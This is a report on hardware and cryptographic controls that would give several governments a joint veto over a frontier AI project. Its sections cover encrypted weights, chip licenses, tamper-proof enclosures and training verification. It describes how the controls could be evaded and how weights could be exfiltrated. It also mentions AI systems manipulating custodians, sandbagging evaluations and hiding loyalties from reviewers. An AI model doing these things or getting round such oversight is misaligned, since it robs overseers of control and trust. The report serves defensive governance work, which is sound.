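Specialized chips would offer a limited speedup. On smaller tasks, the GPU system built by Jayashankar and colleagues matched one published chip design, CraterLake, and was 4.4 times slower than the fastest, which combines several chips. These designs also require advanced manufacturing, which currently makes them impractical to produce widely.

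The larger problem for the founders is that these systems all hide a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model, while the company has the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues state explicitly that they don't protect the weights. A veto requires the weights to be hidden. Simply encrypting them instead of the prompt doesn't work, because the first layer's output is then encrypted too, and every later layer has to multiply one encrypted number by another. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes this as requiring substantially more computation than other homomorphic operations.

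Memory would also be a serious problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-8B's unencrypted weights need 112 terabytes in the format that homomorphic encryption uses. They cut this by a factor of about 100 by exploiting regularities in the format, but encrypted weights look random and probably wouldn't compress this way. At the uncompressed rate, the founders' model would need about 14,000 terabytes.

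Decrypting the answers creates a further risk, because the host could send the founders an encrypted piece of the model and call it an answer. If they decrypted it without checking, they would hand over that part of the weights. One ciphertext in Cachemir's setup holds 32,768 numbers, so about 30 million such requests would reveal a trillion weights, and a busy service might generate 30 million tokens in a day. The founders would therefore need proof that each ciphertext came from the approved computation, which homomorphic encryption does not provide by itself, as Jayashankar and colleagues acknowledge. Multi-party computation has an advantage here, because each founder's machine takes part in every step and can refuse to run an unapproved program.

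### Training on hidden numbers

Training is further behind. In November 2026, *Felid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported fine-tuning a two-layer language model on encrypted data, with 16 examples per batch, in 650 seconds, eight times faster than the best previous system. But the server held the main weights in readable form and left them unchanged. The system trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to reduce the computation in fine-tuning, and only those weights were encrypted. The result is useful for a bank that wants to adapt somebody else's model to its private records, but it is far from training a frontier model.

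The founders would therefore have to train on readable weights and split them afterwards. Even if they ran the finished model with secure computation instead of sealed machines, they would still need sealed machines for training, to keep anyone from copying a checkpoint before the split.

### Giving each founder some of the layers

A compromise that takes less computation is to give each party a few of the model's layers in readable form. The layers run in order, and each party passes its results to the next. Engineers already divide models this way when they are too large to fit on one chip.

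A patient thief could still leave and rejoin under different names until they had collected every layer. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by regularly changing the weights without changing what the model does. They work at Pluralis Research and want volunteers to be able to train a model together and earn money from it, which would be difficult if any volunteer could take a copy.

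In a simple example, two parties each hold one layer of a model. The layers multiply their input by 6 and then 5, so the model multiplies its input by 30. The first party picks a random number, say 2, and tells its neighbor. The first party multiplies its layer by 2 and the neighbor divides its layer by 2, so the layers become 12 and 2.5, which still gives 30. Next time the first party picks 4, and the layers become 48 and 0.625. A thief who has the old first layer and the new second layer gets a model that multiplies its input by 12 × 0.625 = 7.5 instead of 30. In a real model, the parties use random matrices instead of single numbers and delete them after each change.

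This method adds very little overhead compared with cryptography. With a change every 30 seconds, the delay for users rose by 3% and GPU memory use by 10%. Training took 1.6% longer, and the models learned as well as before. Long and colleagues tested the method on models of up to about 1.5 billion weights, but only in simulations on one machine.

They also tried to repair a stolen model made of layers from different times. This took about 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. A host state with half of the project's chips would therefore need about 3.6 months instead of six. A thief could work out how to join two layers faster, using simple algebra, by seeing how the same input looked at the boundary between them at both times. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but it is a greater concern if the thief is a founding government that can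 choose its own prompts.

The protection also assumes that attackers control only a small fraction of the machines. The estimated chance of collecting a matching set of layers is

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where p is the attacker's fraction of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage (a block of consecutive layers), S the number of stages and T the number of time steps. With nine stages, one copy of each and 1% of the machines, this is about 2 in 100 trillion for each additional step. With half the machines, 3pR is already above 1, so the formula promises no protection at all.

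Assigning each founder a fixed stage would stop a thief from moving between stages, but all nine founders could still combine their current layers into a complete model. Running it would also require all nine. To let any six run it, the founders could divide the model into 126 pieces, each held by four of them, like the short key shares described earlier. But then any five founders would have 125 of the 126 pieces in readable form, more than 99% of the model, whereas five shares of a Shamir secret reveal nothing about it. They could also see what went into the missing piece and what came out, which is the data they would need to train a replacement. That would probably take far less than 60% of the original computing, since the other pieces would already fit together.

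Long and colleagues also point out that nobody can inspect the full set of weights for safety problems. The same is true of a model that exists only as secret shares. Outside evaluators could still test its behavior, but a founder worried about hidden loyalties couldn't examine the model's internals without the others' help.

### Keeping back a small essential part

OML, short for "open, monetizable, loyal", is a proposal for distributing a model that people can run on their own computers, but only with the owner's permission for each use. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) describes separating out a small amount of "critical compute" that produces the permission. The owner could hold this part, or several parties could run it through multi-party computation, while everyone else has the rest. The founders would then need slow joint computation for only a small fraction of the model.

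It is hard to make the rest of the model useless without the permission. If the software only checks for a signature, a user can delete the check, and disguising the code only makes that take longer. Encrypting every weight homomorphically would tie the permission to the computation, but Cheng estimates the overhead at around 1,000 times. A mixed design encrypts or seals some layers and disguises the others.

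Even a perfect separation would weaken with use. Cheng shows that someone who has the distributed model and can make unlimited authorized queries can eventually reconstruct what it does. Each answer is an example that helps them learn the missing part, so the founders would have to limit the number of answers. A smaller essential part takes fewer resources to run jointly but is easier to learn.

OML 1.0, the version that works efficiently today, doesn't require the owner's permission before each use. Instead, the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, then asks suspicious services those questions to check whether they are running it. Researchers placed 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, in a model of 8 billion weights without harming its performance. Fingerprints may deter a company from selling a stolen model, but they don't give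 the owner a veto, because a government could run the model inside a closed ministry where the owner can't question it.

### Boxes with a human key

The idea of controlling AI through encryption predates all of these systems. In 2010, Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, proposed "cryptographic boxes" for AI that its makers don't trust. The AI would run under homomorphic encryption, with the key kept elsewhere, so it could affect the world only through whatever people chose to decrypt. In 2017, Andrew Trask, who later founded OpenMined, demonstrated a small neural network that trained with encrypted weights. A human held the key and could decrypt either the whole network or only individual predictions.

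*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a later forum post, proposes training and running an AI under homomorphic encryption and splitting the key among custodians so that using it takes a quorum. The custodians would watch the system's inputs and outputs, and if the AI misbehaved, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible. Under a 6-of-9 rule, four custodians could do this together if nobody had kept backups. To let the custodians use the key without assembling it, the post relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of hiding how a program works even from whoever runs it. By the post's own account, the whole scheme would need an extremely large amount of computing.

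A joint veto is mainly meant to guard against other members, but the same encryption can also guard against the AI, which was Christiano and Trask's main concern. An AI that runs on encrypted weights can't send a readable copy of itself to another computer, because the machine running it doesn't have one.

Several readers of the forum post doubted that this would be enough. One argued that custodians are the most vulnerable part of the scheme because they can detect misbehavior only by reading decrypted output, and an AI could persuade them or help one of them against the others. Another suggested that an AI might be so helpful that people let it run the world. This reader also thought that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing as the scheme.

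The author agreed that humans are the weakest link and that encryption can't solve this, but said the scheme is a marginal improvement on a physical switch, mainly because a thief couldn't use stolen encrypted weights. The author also recommended having both. For the nine founders, protection against theft is the more important benefit, because a switch in an American server room can't disable a copy that has already been stolen.

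## Chips that stop without fresh permission

Even if nobody steals the weights, the host state has engineers who know how to train another model and half of the project's chips. In the earlier example, training one would take them about six months. To prevent this, the founders need a veto over the use of the chips. The usual proposal is to make the chips require an operating license.

Expiring permissions are more complex than a stop command, but a chip's owner could block a stop command because they control every cable that reaches the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that a permission that expires is the only reliable way to turn a chip off remotely.

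### How an operating license works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a cycle with six steps:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, so it can't do useful work yet.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes on to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer agrees, it signs the number with its private key. The result is the license.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the license matches the number it has just generated.
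5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until it gets another license.

The random number keeps the owner from saving an old license and using it again. Petrie's example of a million chips receiving licenses for five years works out to 3.65 trillion licenses (the paper prints 36 trillion), and the chance that a new number matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁶. An attacker would do better to tamper with the random-number generator so that it repeats numbers, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

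The allowance measures work instead of time. If each license covers a week at full speed, a chip can do at most one more week's worth of computing after the founders refuse, whether the host state uses it at once or spreads it over a year. This limit is enough to stop a three-month training run. But an owner who expected a refusal could build up a large allowance by requesting many licenses, so either the authorizer has to limit how often it signs or the chip has to cap the allowance it can hold.

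### A lock in the firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a version that needs no new hardware, only a change to the firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. Each license names one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip accepts only licenses with a higher serial number than any it has used before. Petrie keeps the random number as a fallback for chips that have no safe place to record the highest serial number used.

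He estimates that, in the best case, manufacturers could deliver the lock within 12 months, including to chips they have already sold. NVIDIA's product brief suggests that the H100 has the main features the lock needs. The chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it can refuse to go back to an older version. But it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of protected memory. If each weekly license used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years.

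Serial numbers suit an air-gapped data center because no data has to leave the building. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests bringing licenses in through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. However, owners can stockpile unused licenses. Petrie would prevent this by having chips report that they have used their old licenses before they get new ones, but that requires data to leave the building.

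The firmware lock doesn't stop physical attacks. For example, an attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the voltage just as the chip checks the signature, which sometimes makes the check succeed. Petrie expects such attacks to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

A worse problem for the founders is that anyone with NVIDIA's signing key can bypass the lock without a laboratory, by releasing firmware that omits it. The lock could work well against smugglers and thieves, but it protects against the host state only as long as NVIDIA is willing to refuse its own government.

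### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design builds the lock into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Each "security block" has its own random-number generator, signature checker and allowance. It also does a small but essential job, such as sending data left or right. When its allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, but here they have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

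The blocks take up little space. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Their share of the chip's area could differ somewhat, since designers don't pack all transistors equally tightly. Petrie also warns that scattering thousands of blocks across a chip could complicate its layout.

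The design is mainly meant to resist a secret, non-state project with a $1 billion budget trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a government that openly tries to unlock chips it already has. The standard tool for editing circuits, a focused beam of gallium ions, is too coarse for the features of current AI chips, and an attacker would need thousands of precise edits on every chip. But the attacker could also look for a way to run its program on parts of the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to check the whole layout.

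Building the public key into the circuits protects it from tampering but also makes it permanent. If six founders keep their old key shares after a change of membership, they can continue to license these chips for as long as the chips last. The main design also uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme and one of the methods the December announcements have put in doubt.

Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that breaking one algorithm doesn't defeat them all. Some blocks could use post-quantum signatures. Others could share a secret AES key with the authorizer, or use no cryptography and require 50 randomly chosen bits out of 10,000 secret ones.

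Shared secrets are awkward for a quorum because anyone who knows the secret can issue a license. The founders could divide the blocks into 126 sets and distribute the secrets like the short key shares described earlier, so that any five founders would lack the secrets for one set. But with 1,000 blocks, five colluding founders would have to break only the eight or so blocks in their missing set on each chip. This loses much of the protection that having so many blocks was meant to provide.

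### A guard in a sealed box

The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design enforces licenses through a guarantee processor outside the AI chip. In the strongest version, all data going to or from the AI chip passes through this processor, which can cut the connection when a license expires. It can also enforce more detailed rules, such as allowing only one particular workload. Because the processor is small and separate, its makers could publish its design without revealing how the AI chip works.

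*Technical Options* suggests adapting the network card that already connects AI chips to the rest of the data center. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the chip and the processor. A fine mesh of wires in its walls would detect drilling, and a battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. If someone broke in, the enclosure could destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it, permanently changing thousands of tiny fuses, or igniting a small amount of nanothermite.

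The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for a single B200, and every opening for air or liquid is a possible way in. Repairs are difficult too, because opening the box would defeat its purpose. One box around many chips would be quicker to design, but a single break-in would expose them all. Companies have sold tamper-responsive boxes for small cryptographic devices for decades. *Technical Options* says that states can probably break into even the best current enclosures, though it can't estimate the cost per device.

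| | Firmware lock | Security blocks | Guarantee processor in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Signed firmware, protected memory, chip identity | Thousands of small circuits inside the chip | Separate processor, sealed box, tamper sensors |
| Size or cost | No new hardware | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | Target of 1–2% extra cost, or 5% if regulation requires it |
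| Time to deploy | About a year at best | Years, starting with a new chip generation | 2–4 years if easy to retrofit, 3.7–7.9 if built into new chips |
| Intended to resist | Owners without advanced laboratory tools | A secret $1 billion project, ideally also a state | States acting secretly or openly |

Changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Security blocks would take about as long to introduce.

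### Two billion signatures a day

Petrie doesn't settle who should authorize the chips, but he recommends a quorum because anyone who stole a single authorizer's key could license every chip indefinitely. In the nine-founder project, each license could require a 6-of-9 threshold signature. The host state then couldn't license its own half of the chips on its own, and any four founders could stop all the chips by refusing to sign.

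The difficulty is the number of licenses. Petrie's example has 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day, which requires 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. Computers can handle this. At the FROST speeds reported earlier, about 2.9 milliseconds of work per signature, each founder would need about 67 processor cores. Threshold ECDSA is slower. It takes 1.4 seconds to prepare each signature, so about 32,000 would be in preparation at any moment. But no official can review 23,000 requests per second, so people would have to decide at some level other than the individual license.

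The easiest method is for each founder to run a server that signs every valid request from a registered chip until the founder's government tells it to stop. The server can respond at any hour, which matters because large clusters fail often and a chip that loses power also loses its allowance. *Technical Options* cites a training run at Meta on 16,000 chips that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. But the chips would then keep running if the founders did nothing, which reverses the original default. To restore that default, each server could stop signing after a week unless an official renewed its instructions. The servers would also need as much protection as the keys, since anyone who took over six of them could license every chip.

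The founders could instead sign requests in batches. Software would hash the random numbers in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash was left for the founders to sign. Each block would receive the signature and the hashes along its own branch, which prove that its number was in the batch. For a billion blocks, a branch has 30 hashes and takes up just under a kilobyte. Two signatures a day would then cover every chip, so officials could approve each one in person. They would still need software to confirm that the batch contained only registered chips, and each block would need an extra circuit for hashing. A chip that restarted just after a batch might have to wait 12 hours for the next one.

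The random numbers have to leave the data center, which Petrie mentions as a security problem. Batches would help with this. A thousand 16-byte numbers make 16 kilobytes per chip. An attacker who replaced them with pieces of the encrypted weights, which also look random, could send out the whole 2-terabyte model from a million chips in about two months. If each chip combined its numbers into a single 32-byte hash and sent only that, sending out the model would take about 85 years.

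Buterin's single weekly statement for all hardware would be the easiest to review, but it contains no random number from the chip, so the chip needs another way to check that the statement is new. It could use a trusted clock, or the statements could carry numbers and the chip could keep a permanent count. If the chips relied on a count, an owner could leave some switched off for a year, then feed them 52 old statements in order and get a year of computing after the founders had refused permission.

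The most practical arrangement for the nine founders is probably a weekly decision by people that authorizes the founders' servers to sign for the next seven days.

### Hardware that rivals could trust

Each founder has to believe the chips contain the agreed lock and no hidden way around it. One approach is to publish the design. Aarne and Petrie mention open projects, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, that could serve as a starting point. But a public design can still have a flaw nobody notices. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the designers to justify every choice to experts from the other side. They expect this to work better for software and chip logic than for enclosures, which are harder to analyze and may need a new joint design.

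The factory could also build something other than the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose posting observers from each bloc in the factory, testing every guarantee processor, and picking about one finished device in 1,000 for much closer examination, including detailed imaging of at least some of the chips. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. The chance rises to nearly 100% with 10,000 altered devices and falls to 1% with ten. Sampling is therefore a good defense against secretly unlocking enough chips for a training run, but it does little to stop the theft of weights, for which one altered device may be enough.

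Blocs that don't trust each other's designs could each supply a guarantee processor. Both processors would check everything, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. In the nine-founder project, the US could make one processor and the remaining eight founders could make the second. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they don't consider prohibitive. But either processor could also stop the chip on its own, which creates an opportunity for sabotage. *Technical Options* describes a version with three processors, in which any two can outvote the third.

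Both versions need an enclosure that everyone trusts, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the part that compares the results. The blocs could each build an enclosure, one inside the other, or each could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both blocs a good reason to make them strong.

### Heim's doubts and the replies

*can hardware save us from software*, an online overview of these mechanisms, sums up the hope: "If you control AI hardware, you control AI." Lennart Heim, who helped write an early RAND report on offline licensing, is more cautious. In his 2024 essay, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, he argues that control over computing is only indirect control over AI. He also points out that new hardware takes time to spread and that it is difficult to secure a chip against the person who has it.

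Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a lock on large clusters gradually covers less. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help whoever has the most chips, who will therefore stay ahead and can use stronger models to defend against weaker ones. They aim to control only the most capable models at any given time. That may be enough for a treaty about the most powerful systems, but it is less reassuring if the founders want to prevent one particular model from ever being copied or retrained.

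The delay may be less serious than it seems, because the stock of computing power grows so fast. *Technical Options* cites an estimate that the total power of installed NVIDIA chips multiplies by about 2.3 each year. At that rate, today's chips would make up only about 8% of the total in three years. Aarne and Petrie would also register the old chips and refit some. But the old chips that matter most to the founders are those the host state already has outside the project, and 8% of a much larger total could still be a lot of computing power.

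The doubt about physical security has the weakest reply. Petrie's security blocks would make an attack much more laborious, but nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a state. *Technical Options* replies that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as breaking it would cost more than it is worth. This is a reasonable standard for most rules, but a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage from AI might be willing to spend almost anything. O'Gara and colleagues add two more open problems, which are protecting the owner's secrets and fitting the mechanisms to many kinds of chips and networks.

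### Chip tracking and the Chip Security Act

As of December 2026, an operating license for AI chips is still a proposal. Current chips have some of the parts it would need, such as signed firmware and a secret key that proves the chip's identity. The prototypes that *Technical Options* describes are for monitoring and would not stop a chip. One measures a chip's power use in fine detail, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on signed records of how a model was trained.

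Governments are closer to requiring chip tracking than off-switches, and the two are easily confused. A tracker can show that a chip has probably moved to another country but doesn't stop it from working, whereas an off-switch can stop a chip even if nobody knows where it is.

The most technical form of tracking measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. The measurement is usually only precise enough to identify the country the chip is in.

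The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would require tracking to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster recalled the private reaction of NVIDIA's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when asked to confirm his account. His account concerns tracking, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA considers an off-switch feasible.

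*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic inspections rather than signals from the chip. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move things beforehand.

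The bill will probably pass as part of the annual defense bill. In November it was one of three chip bills senators were considering adding to it. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) also reports his support. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet published the final text of this one.

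The Act would do little for the eight smaller founders. The committee's version covers chips that companies export, or transfer within foreign countries, so it would apply to the project's chips in Japan or Germany but not to the half of its chips in the United States. The Act could still speed up work on secure chip identities, which an operating license also needs.

A tracker becomes an off-switch if the chip must prove its location to keep running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that restrict themselves when they can't confirm they are in an allowed place. Whoever runs the trusted servers could disable a chip by not answering it. If the US ran all the servers, it would have a veto over the other founders' chips, but they would have none over US chips.

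## Making a training run depend on joint approval

An operating license controls whether a chip can run, but not which jobs it runs. During a licensed week, the host state could use its half of the chips to serve an approved model or to start training one that the other founders didn't know about. To control training itself, the founders would have to approve a specific job, and the chips would have to block all others.

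*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an early version of joint approval, in which several parties share the "start switch" for a training run and the chips process only work that every party has signed. It presents the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Treaty drafts have since taken it up. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, four require an authority's approval before training starts. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives joint signing the lowest of four feasibility grades and notes that no prototype exists.

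### What the founders would sign

The founders would sign a short document that identifies the run. It could contain:

- the hash of the training code, including the low-level programs that run on the chips
- the settings, such as the model's size, its starting weights and the random seed
- a commitment to the training data and its order
- a list of the chips that may take part
- the tests that the model must take along the way
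- a compute ceiling, which is the total number of operations the run may use
- an expiry date

A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of data without revealing it. The project could hash the data piece by piece, as with the batches of license requests described earlier, and later prove to an inspector that any single piece belonged to the approved set. The order of the data matters because anyone repeating part of the run needs to know which data came next.

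This works for text that exists before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, so most of the data doesn't exist when the founders sign. They could approve the tasks and the scoring program beforehand, but they would have to rely on logs of the attempts.

### Signing code that few people can judge

An official asked to approve a training run can't tell from a hash whether the run is a good idea. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that veto-holders need to know the relevant features of a run, some of which may be sensitive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that auditing the code could take skilled engineers a lot of time, because a developer might write it so that a violation is difficult to spot. Checking the data is even harder, since nobody can read trillions of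 words to find a few planted documents.

Six signatures therefore represent six judgments only if each founder has its own reviewers. If the smaller founders sign whatever the American team recommends, they are in much the same position as the Bybit signers, who relied on one supplier's website.

A hash is still useful to a founder that can't judge the code. The host can't swap the code after the vote, and if the model turns out to have a hidden loyalty, investigators know which code and data to search. The compute ceiling also takes no programming skill to understand, so a government with no AI experts can refuse a run that is ten times larger than the last one.

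The founders could make review easier by limiting what the code may do. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would check that training code uses only techniques on an approved list. *Technical Options* describes a software framework that gives developers a limited set of functions, some of which could enforce the rules themselves. Reviewers could then study the framework once and read only a short job description for each new run. But engineers would have to wait for approval whenever they invented something the framework didn't support.

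*Technical Options* also suggests that a language model could review the logs, running locally so that it can't leak them. The founders should be careful about where that model comes from, because an insider who had hidden a loyalty in one of the project's models could have that model overlook signs of the same loyalty being trained into the next one.

Even a good review can't ensure that a run is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) stresses that confirming compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on operations, doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. A run can use approved techniques, stay below its limit and still produce a dangerous model, so the founders also need to see results before the run ends.

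### One run in ten portions

Suppose the run needs 10²⁷ operations. The project has 400,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training uses 40% of that speed on average:

10²⁷ / (400,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

The founders could release the computing power in ten portions of 10²⁶ operations. Each portion lasts about a week and gives every chip an allowance of 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The run would go like this:

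1. Six founders sign the document and the first portion.
2. The guarantee processor beside each chip hashes the software it receives and compares the result with the signed document.
3. The chips form an encrypted network. In a protocol from *Technical Options*, each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to particular chips, and gets back a certificate and those chips' public keys. A chip that isn't on the list receives only noise, even if somebody plugs it in.
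4. Training continues until the allowance runs out.
5. The machines encrypt the checkpoint to the quorum and erase their working copy.
6. The founders release the checkpoint to a sealed machine, which runs the agreed tests.
7. If at least six founders are satisfied, they sign the next portion and supply their partial decryptions, so that the chips can load the checkpoint and continue.

If the last step ends in a refusal, or the founders do nothing, the run stops because the chips have no allowance and the half-trained model stays locked.

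*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more automatic version, in which the chips block further training if nobody runs the tests or if the model exceeds an agreed level of capability. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests on purpose, and the report describes detecting this as a very difficult open problem. The founders should therefore not rely too much on a reassuring result, though they should take a worrying one seriously.

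The founders could also vary the quorum during the run. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) mathematically models a similar scheme for AI agents already in use. In each period, a signed license releases computing power that grows with the net support of the people affected, up to a safety ceiling that support cannot raise. Starting an agent takes more support than continuing it, which keeps small changes of opinion from switching it on and off. A training run may call for the opposite, because the last portions produce the most capable model. The founders could require six signatures for the first five portions and seven for the rest. The paper's mathematical model excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it offers little guidance on how many signatures to require.

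### The price of waiting

If the tests and the vote together take a day, the nine breaks between portions add nine idle days, or 12%. At $3 per chip-hour, 400,000 chips cost about $29 million a day, so the breaks would add about $260 million to a run that costs $2.1 billion. Sealed machines slowed training by 11–13% in the single-server tests described earlier. A similar slowdown here would bring the total to about 90 days, which matches the three-month run in the earlier examples.

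Faster chips shorten the run, so the same delay extends it by a larger percentage. *Technical Options* gives the speed of an H100, now two generations old, as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit integers. At that speed and the same 40% use, the run would take about 37 days. Nine idle days would then add 25% to the run time, but would still cost $260 million if the hourly price didn't change.

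The founders can avoid most of this by testing a checkpoint a day before the portion ends and voting while the chips finish the remaining work. The chips then never stand idle if the vote passes on time, but if the founders refuse, the run still gets one more day of training than they wanted. During longer breaks, the chips could do other approved work, such as serving an older model.

Late votes would still stop the chips. With the 95% response rate assumed earlier, a 6-of-9 quorum has a 99.4% chance of approving all ten portions on time, but only a 60% chance if the US must be one of the six.

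Larger portions reduce the number of votes but weaken the veto. With four portions, the three breaks would cost only about $86 million, but each portion would last 18 days. If the model became dangerous on the first day of a portion, the founders might not find out for more than two weeks. Weekly decisions seem most practical for operating licenses, so weekly portions would also let the founders make both decisions at the same meeting.

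### Checking that the approved job ran

A state might be able to break the locks on its chips, so the other founders need separate evidence, such as a signed log, that the approved job ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes guarantee processors that attach "receipts" to their results, recording how many operations and which data went into them. Adding up the receipts, back to the random starting weights, gives the total for the model.

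*Technical Options* estimates that a detailed log of one chip's work might take up 10 kilobytes per second. At that rate, the founders' run would produce 4 gigabytes per second, or 25 petabytes over 72 days. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working prototype that records signed hashes of training inputs and outputs, but it handles only simple classification and prediction tasks on tables and images.

Logs can also show that the chips did nothing else, if the approved work accounts for all of their capacity. But the run uses only 40% of the chips' top speed. If the host claimed 35% and secretly used the other five percentage points, it would gain 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations over the 72 days, more than a whole portion. Baker and colleagues list predicting a cluster's efficiency and power draw for a given job as an open research problem.

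A stronger check is to repeat parts of the run. In Ansari's description, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records which data the model has seen. A checker later starts from one snapshot, repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot. *OVIG* (2026) randomly selects the stretches to repeat only after the developer has committed to the whole record, so the developer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. A committee repeats them, and the developer gets paid only if every one passes. Payment would be a weak incentive for a host state, but the founders could withhold the next portion.

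Suppose the founders' machines save 10,000 snapshots, one about every ten minutes. If the host altered 1% of the stretches of training between snapshots, checking 300 stretches at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered stretch (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The checks would use 3% of the run's computing power, which would cost about $62 million, and 12,000 chips could keep up with the run. The snapshots would fill at least 20 petabytes. But if the host altered only one stretch, perhaps to plant a hidden loyalty in the model, the same checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

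Repeating a training run may not reproduce the original exactly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. *OVIG* accepts differences within a measured boundary, so small dishonest changes could pass. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

The checks need a trusted place to run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data center that the parties build and secure together. The developer would bring the real code and data there and prove that they match the earlier commitments, and only the verdict would leave the data center. The founders would then have another building to protect from theft.

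### Watching the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data center. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

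The device also overwrites spare fields in network messages and evens out their timing, because either could carry a hidden signal. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment is doing.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 chips were busy serving customers, this would total 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the founders' 2-terabyte model in under five days. The founders could avoid this leak by serving the model from a different building, since a data center used only for training sends no answers to customers.

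The device stops the results of unapproved work from leaving through the cables, but it doesn't stop the work itself. This contains the results only if they have no other way out of the building, so guarding against a host state requires foreign inspectors at the doors.

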